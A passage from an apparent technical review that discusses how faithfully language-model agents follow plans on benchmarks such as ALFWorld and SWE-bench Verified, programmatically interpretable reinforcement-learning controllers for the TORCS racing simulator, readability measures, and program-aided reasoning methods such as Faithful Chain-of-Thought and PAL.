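| Tasks | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
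|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for three of the four benchmarks, but the full results range from 12.1 per cent for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified to 67.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena.

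Agents rarely carried out long plans in full. Some decline is inevitable, because a longer plan gives the agent more chances to miss a step. If an agent were equally likely to carry out every step, doubling the length of the plan would square its chance of completing the whole plan. The Mind2Web results roughly fit this pattern. Agents there completed between 25 and 39 per cent of plans with four or five steps, which predicts 6 to 15 per cent for plans twice as long, and the table shows 9 to 13 per cent. On ALFWorld, the same calculation predicts 13 to 25 per cent, but agents completed almost no plans of that length. They seem to drift further from the plan as the run goes on, although some of the figures for long plans come from very few runs.

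These percentages are approximate, because people also disagree about what counts as following a plan. Two annotators independently judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's kappa with each annotator was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34.

### Success with an enforced plan

The next table gives success rates for DeepSeek-V4. The "best mode" column shows the result of using the most successful mode for every task. The last column shows the result when the model chose a mode for each task.

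| Tasks | No plan | Plan as advice | Enforced, best mode | Enforced, model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 91.8% (Search) | 72.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% (Hierarchical) | 41.5% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 58.0% (Search) | 46.0% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.7% (Search) | 5.1% |

Oota and colleagues emphasise how much better the best enforced mode does than an advisory plan. The success rate rises from 48 to 92 per cent on ALFWorld and from 36 to 44 per cent on the software bugs. But the researchers identified the best mode by running all four on the test tasks, and a developer facing new tasks would not know it in advance. When the model chose the mode, the agent still did much better on ALFWorld than with an advisory plan, but slightly worse on WebArena.

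The models were poor at choosing a mode. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4's choices led to success in 72.1 per cent of tasks, while shuffling the same choices randomly among the tasks would have given 74.5 per cent. Letting the model reason before choosing lowered its success rate to 65.6 per cent. Adding examples of tasks for which only one mode had worked then raised it to 81.2 per cent.

The modes did not all help equally. With DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, the agent succeeded in 55.6 per cent of tasks in Predefined mode, 63.3 per cent in Sequential and 84.0 per cent in Hierarchical. Predefined, the most rigid mode, therefore gained the least over an advisory plan. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 37.2 per cent, slightly below the agent with no plan. Making an agent work through a fixed list is evidently not enough to produce the large gains. The better modes also change how the agent explores, divides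 up the work or recovers from a bad start.

### How much extra computation explains

Search has an advantage because it tries each task about 3.3 times on average. To see how much this mattered, the researchers ran the agent without a plan three times on each task and used the same kind of judge to pick the best attempt.

Having a judge choose among several attempts raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld from 44.0 to 52.6 per cent, still far below Search's 91.8 per cent. Even if the judge had always picked a successful attempt when there was one, the rate would have been only 60.0 per cent. Extra attempts therefore explain only a small part of Search's gain.

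Repeated attempts and a judge explain much more of the benefit on SWE-bench Verified. Three attempts without a plan, plus a judge, scored 41.0 per cent, compared with 44.2 per cent for Hierarchical, the best mode. This recovered 5 of the 8 points by which Hierarchical beat the advisory plan. For Qwen3.6-35B, the same method recovered 8 of almost 11 points, so a developer could get more than half of the benefit on these bugs without a plan.

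This comparison matches the number of attempts, but not the amount of text the models generate. Hierarchical usually calls the model far more often than a ReAct loop does, and the researchers did not give the agent without a plan an equal allowance. They report that Search used less text than Hierarchical on ALFWorld and still succeeded more often with DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6-35B, so the amount of text alone doesn't determine success. Generating more text could still account for some of Hierarchical's lead over the simpler agents.

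### Enforced steps that the agent may ignore

The researchers did not use their matching program on the enforced plans. They count these plans as faithful to the declared order *by construction*, because the code hands out the steps in that order and records each one. The record shows which step each worker received, but not what the worker did with it.

The difference matters because several of the prompts allow workers to depart from the plan. On ALFWorld, the Predefined and Hierarchical prompts describe a step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and instruct the worker to ignore it if the task needs something else. The Search prompt contains a similar instruction. A worker could receive all six steps of a plan in order but carry out only four, and that run would fail by the standard the researchers applied to advisory plans.

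Plan adherence was measured separately. The table shows the average share of planned steps that agents completed when plans were enforced. It omits Search, whose plans are competing alternatives.

| Mode | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 86–93% | 30–31% |
| Sequential | 100% | 100% |
| Hierarchical | 79–85% | 16–27% |

Sequential mode can rewrite the remaining steps, and the agent then only has to complete the revised version, which makes the mode's perfect scores less impressive. Hierarchical was the most successful mode on SWE-bench Verified, but its agents completed at most about a quarter of their planned steps there. DeepSeek-V4 planned almost 14 steps per bug and completed two. Although the researchers class the plan as enforced, reading it in advance would have given a poor idea of what the agent was going to do.

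An LLMCompiler graph leaves less room for this, because each step is an exact tool call that the code runs as written. The hierarchical agents' steps were short instructions in English, such as finding the cause of a bug, and a language model had to decide what each one meant in practice.

### Scoring a coding agent's compliance

Many coding agents work from a plan that their developers wrote. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of one such agent, SWE-agent, with four different language models. Most of the runs were on SWE-bench Verified. The agent's standard plan has four phases:

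1. *Navigate*: find and read the relevant code.
2. *Reproduce*: write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. *Patch*: change the code to fix the bug.
4. *Validate*: run that test and new ones on the changed code.

The plan is part of the agent's instructions, so it is not the agent's own explanation. Nothing enforces it, though, so a supervisor who reads it must still ask whether the agent will follow it, as with a plan the agent wrote itself. Because the plan is the same for every bug, the researchers could change it and observe the effect.

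They labelled each action with its phase and calculated three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

```
phase compliance = planned phases that occur / planned phases

order compliance = L / planned phases

phase fidelity   = planned phases / all phases that are planned or occur

plan compliance  = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)
```

L is the size of the largest set of planned phases that first occur in the same order as in the plan.

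In one run, the agent first navigated at step 5, reproduced the bug at step 1, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10, which gives the list 5, 1, 8, 10. The longest increasing series is 1, 8, 10 (or 5, 8, 10), so L is 3 and order compliance is 3/4. All four phases occur, so phase compliance is 1. If the run contained no unplanned phases, its plan compliance would be the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91.

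That score is high for a run in which the agent wrote a test before reading the code, had to keep changing the test, and failed to fix the bug. In another run, the agent navigated, patched and submitted its work without reproducing the bug or validating the patch. That run's phase compliance and order compliance were both 1/2, which gives an overall score of 0.63 if there were no unplanned phases. Because an agent can skip half its plan and still score well above 0.5, the scores are more useful for comparing runs than for deciding whether a particular run followed the plan.

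The labels are reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand and agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the software (kappa 0.99). People evidently find it much easier to say what kind of action an agent took than to judge whether a whole run followed a plan.

### Why the standard plan helped

With every model, the agent fixed fewer bugs without the plan. The drop was largest for the two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, which tended to patch the code as soon as they found it, often without reproducing the bug or testing the patch. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, because they followed much of the same routine without instructions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' training.

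DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least closely of the four, yet its performance dropped sharply when the plan was removed. A plan can evidently influence an agent that follows it poorly. Removing the plan and observing the change therefore tests its influence more directly than measuring compliance does, much as removing an agent's written reasoning tests the influence of that reasoning.

The link between compliance and success is less consistent. Compliance was significantly higher in successful runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini, it was slightly higher in unsuccessful runs, although the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, where it was also more likely to fail.

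Some agents did better when they departed from the plan. For each model, there were between 4 and 16 bugs that it consistently fixed without the plan and consistently failed to fix with it. In the cases the researchers inspected, the agent with a plan wrote an incorrect test for the bug, then kept changing its patch but failed to pass the test. The agent without a plan skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The bugs and their fixes are public, so a model may have remembered the answer from its training rather than shown good judgement.

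### Why an incomplete plan did worse than none

The researchers also removed single phases from the plan. Overall, they found that agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. With no plan, an agent falls back on its own habits, which may include the phase that the incomplete plan leaves out. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out the reproduction phase. Both fixed noticeably fewer bugs with the incomplete plan.

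The effect depended on which phase was missing. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it normally used that phase to find and correct mistakes in its patches. DeepSeek-V3 often skipped validation anyway and did only slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1 did very badly with incomplete plans, partly because in 349 runs without the reproduction phase it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format and the system could not run them. Those runs are weak evidence about planning, since the model failed to operate the software.

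Adding sensible steps to the plan could also hurt performance. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs when the plan began with running the project's existing tests. The long test reports seem to have led it to set up the test environment instead of looking for the bug. Adding a final step to summarize the changes made little difference to any model except DeepSeek-R1, which again had trouble with its tool calls.

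Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models. Liu and colleagues think the original instructions lose influence as the prompt fills with code and error messages, which could also explain why agents so rarely kept to long plans on ALFWorld. However, the reminders clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. They may have helped the other models by returning them to the main task rather than by making them complete more of the plan's phases.

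The researchers repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection that models are less likely to have seen in training. Compliance was 13 per cent lower on average, but this comparison covers only 31 bugs because the models could fix so few. The researchers recommend treating low compliance as a warning during a run, but advise against training agents to maximise compliance, because an agent sometimes has good reason to change a plan.

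### Judging a plan by its appearance

A supervisor who reads a plan before the agent starts has to judge it without knowing the outcome. Oota and colleagues had a language model do this, rating ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 given only the goal, the available tools and the plan. The ratings barely predicted success on individual tasks, with a correlation never above 0.18 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). DeepSeek-V4's Sequential plans averaged 2.84 and succeeded in 64 per cent of tasks, while its Search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded in 91 per cent.

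A plan that looks sensible can also mislead people. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking a flight. The assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps, and a language model then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the plan before the assistant started, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

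The plans for three of the tasks had flaws, some of which were not obvious. For example, the currency task required two exchanges. A single step covering both would look fine, but the assistant could turn it into only one action, so one exchange might never happen.

The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result. An answer counted as *calibrated* if the person trusted a plan that experts had given the top rating, or distrusted one with any lower rating. The researchers also asked about the execution and compared those answers with whether the result was correct.

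Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and correct mistakes during execution, which improved the assistant's performance. But it did not help them judge when to trust the assistant. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans led people to trust it when it was wrong. Taking part also demanded more mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, their edits made the plan worse.

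The test of calibration was strict, since it counted people as wrong if they trusted a plan with one missing detail. The choice of tasks is a larger problem. The three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that pilot participants had rated riskiest, including a credit card payment, and all the low-risk tasks had correct plans. People may trust an assistant less with their money whatever its plan, so the study cannot cleanly separate the effect of a bad plan from the effect of a risky task.

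## A racing-car controller made by filling in a program sketch

The hierarchical agents in the previous section received each step as a short English instruction, which they often did not follow. If the plan is a program, a computer carries it out exactly as written, but it is hard to find a program that is short enough to read and does the job well. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such a program to drive a simulated racing car. They wrote the outline of a controller, and a search procedure filled in the rest by imitating a neural network that could already drive.

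### Programs with holes

The outline is a program sketch, an idea from software engineering. In 2006, Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, presented a language in which a programmer writes part of a program and separately specifies what the finished program must do. Software called a synthesizer then completes it. Solar-Lezama, in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis* (2009), gives this small example:

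```
int bar(int x) {
    int t = x * ??;
    assert t == x + x;
    return t;
}
```

The hole `??` stands for an unknown whole number. The assertion requires t to equal x + x for every input, so the number must be 2.

The synthesizer finds it without trying every number on every input. It starts with one random input, say 0. Any number works for 0, so it might propose 5. A checker then looks for an input where 5 fails and finds 1, because 1 × 5 is not 1 + 1. The synthesizer adds 1 to its list of inputs, and only 2 works for both. The checker finds no input where 2 fails, so the search ends. On a laptop, the same method took less than a minute to complete a program that reverses very short lists.

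Nobody can write such an assertion for a racing car, because nobody knows the correct steering angle at every moment. The designers can only score how well the car drove, so Verma and colleagues search for the program with the highest score instead of one that passes a test. The holes in their sketch are also larger, because the search has to find whole conditions and decide how many branches the program needs.

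In 2017, Jacob Andreas, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine used the similar term *policy sketch* for an ordered list of subtask names, such as "get wood" followed by "use workbench". The agent learns a separate neural policy for each name. Unlike a program sketch, the list contains no code, so a reader can't see how the agent carries out the subtasks.

### A sketch for driving

The car drives in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. At each moment the controller receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration. The programs use a small language with constants, arithmetic and two operations on sensor histories. `peek` returns one reading from a sensor's history, and `fold` combines several, for example by adding them.

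This language allows far too many programs. When the researchers searched it without a sketch, they found nothing in twelve hours that could complete a lap. Their sketch restricts the search to PID controllers, a standard engineering tool for keeping a quantity near a target, and to programs that switch between them:

```
controller =    c₁ × (target − current reading)
              + c₂ × (sum of the last five values of target − reading)
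              + c₃ × (previous reading − current reading)

program    =  controller
              or: if condition then program else program
```

In a PID controller, the proportional term responds to how far off the reading is now, the integral term to how far off it has been lately, and the derivative term to how fast it is changing. Each condition checks whether a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings is above zero, and a program can join several conditions with "and" or "or". The search chooses the sensors, the constants, the conditions and the number of branches, up to five nested "if" statements. If two programs' lap times differ by less than a second, the search keeps the one with fewer "if" statements.

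### Imitating a neural driver

Even with the sketch, scoring programs by their reward gives the search little guidance, because a tiny change to a program can send the car into a wall. The researchers' method, Neurally Directed Program Search, avoids part of this problem by first training a neural network to drive and then looking for the program that behaves most like it:

1. The neural driver completes a lap, and the method records the sensor histories and the driver's actions.
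2. The method builds a pool of programs that fit the sketch and imitate those actions, tries them on the track, and keeps the one with the highest reward.
3. That program drives a lap. For each situation it meets, the method records what the neural driver would have done and adds this to the examples.
4. Among programs with a similar structure, the method picks the one closest to the neural driver on all the examples so far.
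5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

The distance between a program e and the neural driver N adds up the differences between their actions over the set H of recorded histories:

```
distance = Σ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖     for all h in H
```

Step 3 matters because a program soon strays from the neural driver's path, and recordings of good driving contain no examples of how to recover. Without that step, the search again found no program that could complete a lap.

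### Reading the steering program

After training on Aalborg, the harder of two tracks, the search produced this steering program. Here p is the car's position across the track, with 0 at the centre:

```
steering =   0.97 × (0 − p now)
          +  0.05 × (sum of the last five values of 0 − p)
          + 49.98 × (p one step ago − p now)
```

The program steers towards the centre line, using one of the 29 sensors. The third constant is much the largest, and its effect is clearest in two invented situations. In both, the car is now at 0.10, but it arrived there from opposite directions:

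```
last five positions                   three terms                total
0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10     −0.097  −0.020  −0.500       −0.617
0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10     −0.097  −0.030  +0.500       +0.373
```

In the first situation the car is drifting outwards, and the program steers it back towards the centre. In the second the car is already returning, and the program steers away from the centre so that it doesn't overshoot. A passenger who saw only the second movement might think it was a mistake. The program also contains nothing about the road ahead, so a reader can tell that the car will respond to a bend only after it has begun to drift.

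The acceleration program from the same track is almost as short. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the car is within 0.001 of the centre, and 0.40 otherwise. On the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, the targets are 0.64 and 0.60, so a reader can easily see that the car takes Aalborg more slowly.

The "if" may be the least important line in these programs, though it looks like the most meaningful. When the researchers banned branches, the lap time rose by only 0.04 seconds on CG-Speedway-1, but by about six seconds on Aalborg. Every line of an executed program is faithful, but a reader still has to change lines and rerun the program to find out which ones matter.

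Short programs also suit mathematical proof. Verification software showed that if the engine speed has hardly changed over the last few readings, the acceleration command cannot change by more than 0.49 from one step to the next. This proof covers only the program's commands, not whether the car stays on the road. The tools of the time could not check the neural driver, which had three layers of 600 units.

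### Lap times and unfamiliar tracks

The table gives average lap times in seconds.

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural driver | 54.3 | 109.7 |
| Program | 61.6 | 158.9 |
| Program without branches | 61.6 | 165.1 |
| Program found without a neural teacher | 127.1 | no program finished |

The program was 13 per cent slower than its teacher, the neural driver, on the easier track and 45 per cent slower on Aalborg. It steered more gently, in that the standard deviation of its steering commands over a race was about a quarter of the neural driver's. This measures how widely the commands vary, though not how abruptly. Because the two steer so differently, the program is a poor account of how the neural driver steers, although it does explain its own driving.

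The program did better when conditions changed. The researchers tested the drivers from each training track on two new tracks of similar difficulty. The program finished on all four new tracks, while the neural driver crashed on all of them, although it covered almost a full lap of Ruudskogen first. In another test, the position and engine-speed sensors went blank half the time. The neural driver crashed within 71 metres on both training tracks. The program, which depends on those same two sensors, travelled 1,976 metres on one and 1,477 metres on the other.

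### Why the program was slower

Part of the gap comes from the limited language, since the PID controllers the search found react only to position and engine speed. Imitation also contributes, because the program that imitates a fast driver most closely is not necessarily the fastest. The search may also miss the best program, since it can examine only a small fraction of those the sketch allows.

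In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce the performance lost in imitation. Their method, PROPEL, begins with a working program and trains a neural network to add small corrections to its output. It then searches for a new program that imitates the corrected driver, and repeats the process. This keeps the corrected driver close to what a program can copy.

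The next table shows the median best lap time in seconds over 25 training runs and the share of runs that ended in crashes.

| Method | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural driver | 89.7 (28%) | 101.1 (40%) | most crashed (68%) |
| 2018 program search | 126.8 (28%) | 163.3 (40%) | most crashed (68%) |
| PROPEL with PID programs | 119.2 (4%) | 147.3 (12%) | 124.6 (16%) |
| PROPEL with decision trees | 79.4 (4%) | 109.8 (16%) | 118.8 (24%) |

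The 2018 method had the same crash rate as its teacher on every track, so a program that imitates a bad driver apparently copies its failures. PROPEL crashed much less and was somewhat faster. Some of its reliability came from starting with a hand-written controller, which was very slow but never crashed. When the researchers started it with neural drivers instead, it failed on several tracks.

The decision trees were faster than the neural driver on E-Road and not far behind it on Aalborg. This suggests much of the remaining gap comes from the PID sketch rather than from readable policies in general. But the trees did worse than the PID programs on new tracks, and a tree with many branches can be harder to read than a formula with three terms.

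### Learning a program from rewards alone

Reinforcement learning improves a neural network through many tiny adjustments. A program's structure can't be adjusted this way, because a program either contains a branch or it doesn't. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, avoided this problem by training a weighted blend of all the programs their language allows, up to a maximum depth. Wherever a program could either stop or branch again, the blend mixes both options, and training adjusts the weights along with the constants. The method, which needs no neural teacher, then keeps the highest-weighted option at each point and trains the remaining program further.

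Qiu and Zhu tested the method on simulated robots. In a maze, a four-legged robot finished with an average of 10 per cent of the distance to its goal left, compared with 33 per cent when it ran a program that imitated a neural network. The method also beat imitation in the three other tasks, though by a smaller margin in one.

These programs are readable only at the top level. One branch of the maze program combines 95 per cent of a skill called "up" with 5 per cent of "left", and each skill is a separately trained neural network. A reader can see when the robot heads up the maze but not how it moves its legs. When the programs had to use simple formulas instead, the robot finished with 87 per cent of the distance remaining. The printed "if" is also slightly misleading, because near the boundary between two conditions the program mixes the actions from both branches instead of choosing one.

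Keeping one program from the blend can be costly, as Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, found. If two programs each contribute something useful, discarding the weaker one may ruin the policy. Their method pushes the blend towards a single program while it is still training. It measures how spread out the weights are with entropy, H, which is 0 when one program has all the weight:

```
H = − Σ pᵢ log pᵢ         (pᵢ is the weight of program i)

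weight discarded  ≤  1 − exp(−H)  ≤  H
```

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, H is 0.67, and keeping only the first program discards 40 per cent of the blend. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, H is 0.06 and only 1 per cent is discarded. Hu and colleagues prove that the possible change in reward is proportional to the weight discarded. Training therefore penalises H when it is above a small target and adjusts the strength of the penalty automatically. Applying a strong penalty too early makes the method settle on a poor program before it has explored the alternatives.

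The table shows average rewards over three runs, where higher is better. The middle columns show results for successive stages of Qiu and Zhu's method. In DoorKey, an agent has to find a key and open a door. The other two tasks involve simulated robots.

| Task | Neural network | Blend | Program kept from the blend | After further training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
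| HalfCheetah Hurdle | −780 | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze | −657 | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

DiPRL avoided most of the damage, but in Ant CrossMaze the unreadable blend still earned more reward than DiPRL's single program. The neural network is a weak comparison for the two robot tasks because its training method is known to struggle with them. On the five simpler tasks, DiPRL matched the network on one and came fairly close on the others. In landing a spacecraft, for example, it scored 260 against the network's 283. Hu and colleagues did not test DiPRL on TORCS, so it is unknown whether it would close the gap in lap times.

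### Do programs generalise better?

The crashes on new tracks helped establish the view that programs generalise better than neural networks. In the 2019 experiments, programs did transfer better, but far from reliably. Verma and colleagues trained drivers on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four. At least half the PID programs finished in 10 of the 20 combinations of training and test track, while at least half the neural drivers finished in 2.

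At the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, argued that much of the advantage came from differences in training. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training situations.) They suspected that the programs survived sharp bends simply because they drove more slowly. The 2025 version of their work, *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, describes a direct test, in which they changed how strongly the reward favours speed:

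```
reward = β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V × |d|
```

V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track, and d is its distance from the centre. The original experiments used β = 1. The researchers trained new neural drivers with β = 0.5, which rewards speed less. The table gives lap times in seconds, and the last column also shows how many of the drivers that had learned the training track finished on the new one.

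| Track | Program | Original neural driver | Cautious neural driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 62 | 54 | 77 |
| CG Track 2 | 101 | crashed | 108 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 112 | crashed | 114 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 159 | 110 | 144 |
| Alpine 2 | 197 | crashed | 193 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 200 | crashed | 166 (4 of 4) |

The cautious drivers usually finished on tracks where the original ones had always crashed, and on Ruudskogen they were much faster than the program. However, their laps on the training tracks were slower. This trade-off between speed and safety exists whether or not anyone can read the policy.

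However, only 13 of 30 cautious drivers learned to complete CG-Speedway-1, and only 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. A developer who trained only one would have roughly a 30 per cent chance of getting a driver that could finish on a given new track. The three original programs all transferred, but in the 2019 paper's 25 runs, the same search often produced programs that crashed even on their training tracks.

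Karel is a grid world in which a robot moves and picks up markers. Earlier researchers had trained agents on small grids and tested them on 100 by 100 grids, where programs did much better than neural networks. But the programs could check only the squares next to the robot, while one of the main neural agents received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same local view as the programs, plus its last action. The network needs the last action because some situations, such as going up a staircase and coming down it, look identical in the local view. The table shows average scores on the large grids, out of a maximum of 1.

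| Task | Programs | Network that sees the whole grid | Small network with local view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The network did better with a smaller view because it could no longer pick up coincidences in distant parts of the grid. An agent with a local view can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. Neither programs nor networks succeeded at Harvester on the large grid.

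The results for Parking are less clear. The agent has to leave a parking space, and the test spaces are tighter than those in training. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of 15 neural networks did. On average, the networks solved 18 per cent of the test cases and the programs 16 per cent. In training, the networks had solved 86 per cent and the programs only 26 per cent, so the networks' success rate fell much further in the tighter spaces. The 2026 paper's claim that neural policies "can match or exceed" programs on all three benchmarks is well supported for Karel, and for TORCS if training succeeds. For Parking, it depends on whether one counts average success or the policies that solve every test case.

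### When a program should win

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* explains generalisation by two conditions rather than by whether programs are better than networks. The chosen form must be able to express a policy that generalises, and the training method must be able to find it. In the three benchmarks, both programs and networks could express a good solution, and the changes to training helped the networks find one.

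Programs should have an advantage when the solution needs something that networks struggle to learn, such as a growing list of places still to explore. To illustrate this, the researchers designed a maze with wider corridors, where following a wall no longer works. A neural network with memory scored 0.09 out of 1 on 20-by-20 maps and 0.11 on 100-by-100 maps. A program written by a language model scored 1.00 on both. The program used breadth-first search, which explores outwards from the start and keeps a queue of squares to visit next.

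The published program looks up the position of every wall and of the goal before it moves, while the neural agent apparently had only a local view. Some of the program's advantage may come from having this map, a kind of flaw the researchers had found in earlier work. A fairer test would give the map to both agents or to neither. The result also comes from a single run of the program search.

### Measuring readability without readers

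The case for programs as explanations depends on people being able to read them. Verma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that experiments cannot easily demonstrate interpretability, and they offered example programs instead. Hu and colleagues also left studies with people for later. One of their programs balances a pole on a moving cart and earns the maximum score:

```
if −0.16 − 0.31 × (cart position) − 2.1 × (cart speed)
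         − 6.6 × (pole angle) − 2.3 × (pole's turning speed) > 0:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

It is short, but readers may disagree about how well they understand it.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for a measure that needs no volunteers. They started from *simulatability*, a person's ability to work out what the policy will do. They estimated the effort of working out an action by hand from the time a computer takes to choose one, and the effort of reading the whole policy from its size in bytes. The two can differ, because a person following a large decision tree reads only one path for each decision.

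The measurements make sense only if every policy is in the same form, because a single line such as `policy.predict(s)` can run ten operations or ten thousand. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" each policy into plain Python that writes out every calculation, and timed the policies on the same processor. Before unfolding, large and small policies of the same type got almost the same scores, which contradicts earlier studies with people.

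Researchers trained about 40,000 policies to imitate neural experts, using linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and very small neural networks. Trees were easier to understand than networks when measured by time, but a compact network could be easier than a tree when measured by size. The size result agrees with earlier arguments that a deep tree can be harder to grasp as a whole than a small network.

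More readable policies did not always perform worse. In the spacecraft-landing task, the researchers could simplify the policy up to a point without losing reward, and a small network gave the best balance between simplicity and reward. In the video game Pong, a tree did best, and only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. The researchers suggest that simplicity can stop a policy from learning chance patterns in its training data. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports tree programs that match the performance of the neural networks they learned from and that people can explain and edit.

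In these cases, making the policy readable did not hurt its performance, but that doesn't mean it usually won't. On the simulated robots and Atari games, the simpler policies did worse on average than the experts they imitated. None of them solved the submarine game Seaquest, in which 180 numbers describe each situation. The more numbers a task involves, the harder it is to keep a good policy small.

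The two measures also leave out much of what makes a program understandable. Replacing "pole angle" with "f2" makes the program above shorter and no slower, but harder to follow. The racing car's steering formula would score very well, since anyone with a calculator can work out the next command. But understanding why the car steers away from the centre requires comparing several moments, and neither the time for one decision nor the length of the code reflects that effort.

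## Language models that write a program as their answer or policy

Given a question or command in English, a language model can write a program in seconds, with far less preparation than the racing-car search needed. A computer then runs the program to get the answer or move a robot. Some researchers call such a program faithful by construction, because running it produced the result.

### Translating a question into code

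*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) begins with a fault in ordinary chain of thought, which is that a model's answer may not follow from its reasoning. In one problem, John sells some of his 13 Lego sets for $15 each, buys eight video games at $20 each, and has $5 left. A language model worked out that the games cost $160, made mistakes in the next steps, and arrived at $200. It then wrote that John had 0 sets left, which didn't follow from any of its steps. The correct answer is two.

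Their method prevents this by dividing the work into two stages. In the translation stage, a language model breaks the question into subquestions and writes code to answer each one. In the problem-solving stage, the code is run by a deterministic solver, which is ordinary software that always gives the same answer for the same code.

Suppose Royce takes 40 minutes more than twice as long as Rob to shingle a house, and Rob takes two hours. To find Royce's time in minutes, the model writes, in slightly shortened form:

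```
# 1. How many minutes does Rob take? (independent)
minutes_rob = 2 * 60
# 2. How many minutes does Royce take? (depends on 1)
minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40
# 3. Final answer (depends on 2)
answer = minutes_royce
```

The solver, in this case Python, runs the code and returns 280. With ordinary chain of thought, the model mixed up hours and minutes and answered 120.

The solver does more of the work in planning problems. If a user has spilled a Coke and wants the robot to throw it away and bring something to clean with, the model writes only the goal:

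```
(and (at coke trash)
     (at sponge user))
```

A planning program then works out the eight actions, from finding the Coke to handing over the sponge.

### Where the programs were more accurate

The table compares the method with ordinary chain of thought, using Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The first row shows the average across five sets of problems.

| Type of question | Chain of thought | Program and solver |
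|---|---|---|
| Mathematics word problems | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| Plans for a kitchen robot | 86.4% | 89.3% |
| Working out dates | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Family relationships in a story | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| Plausibility of sentences about sport | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| General knowledge in several steps | 72.5% | 63.0% |

The general-knowledge questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", are hard mainly because the model has to recall the right facts, which a solver can't help with. The model also had to write its answers in Datalog, a logic language that was probably rare in its training data. Syntax errors accounted for 29 per cent of the cases where chain of thought was right and the program was wrong.

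*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a similar method, Program-Aided Language Models, mainly to improve accuracy. With Codex, the method solved 72.0 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 65.6 per cent for chain of thought. When the researchers put much larger numbers into the same problems, the method's score fell to 61.2 per cent and chain of thought's fell to 23.1 per cent. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the model's prose reasoning was nearly the same with large numbers as with small ones, so the model's main difficulty was arithmetic.

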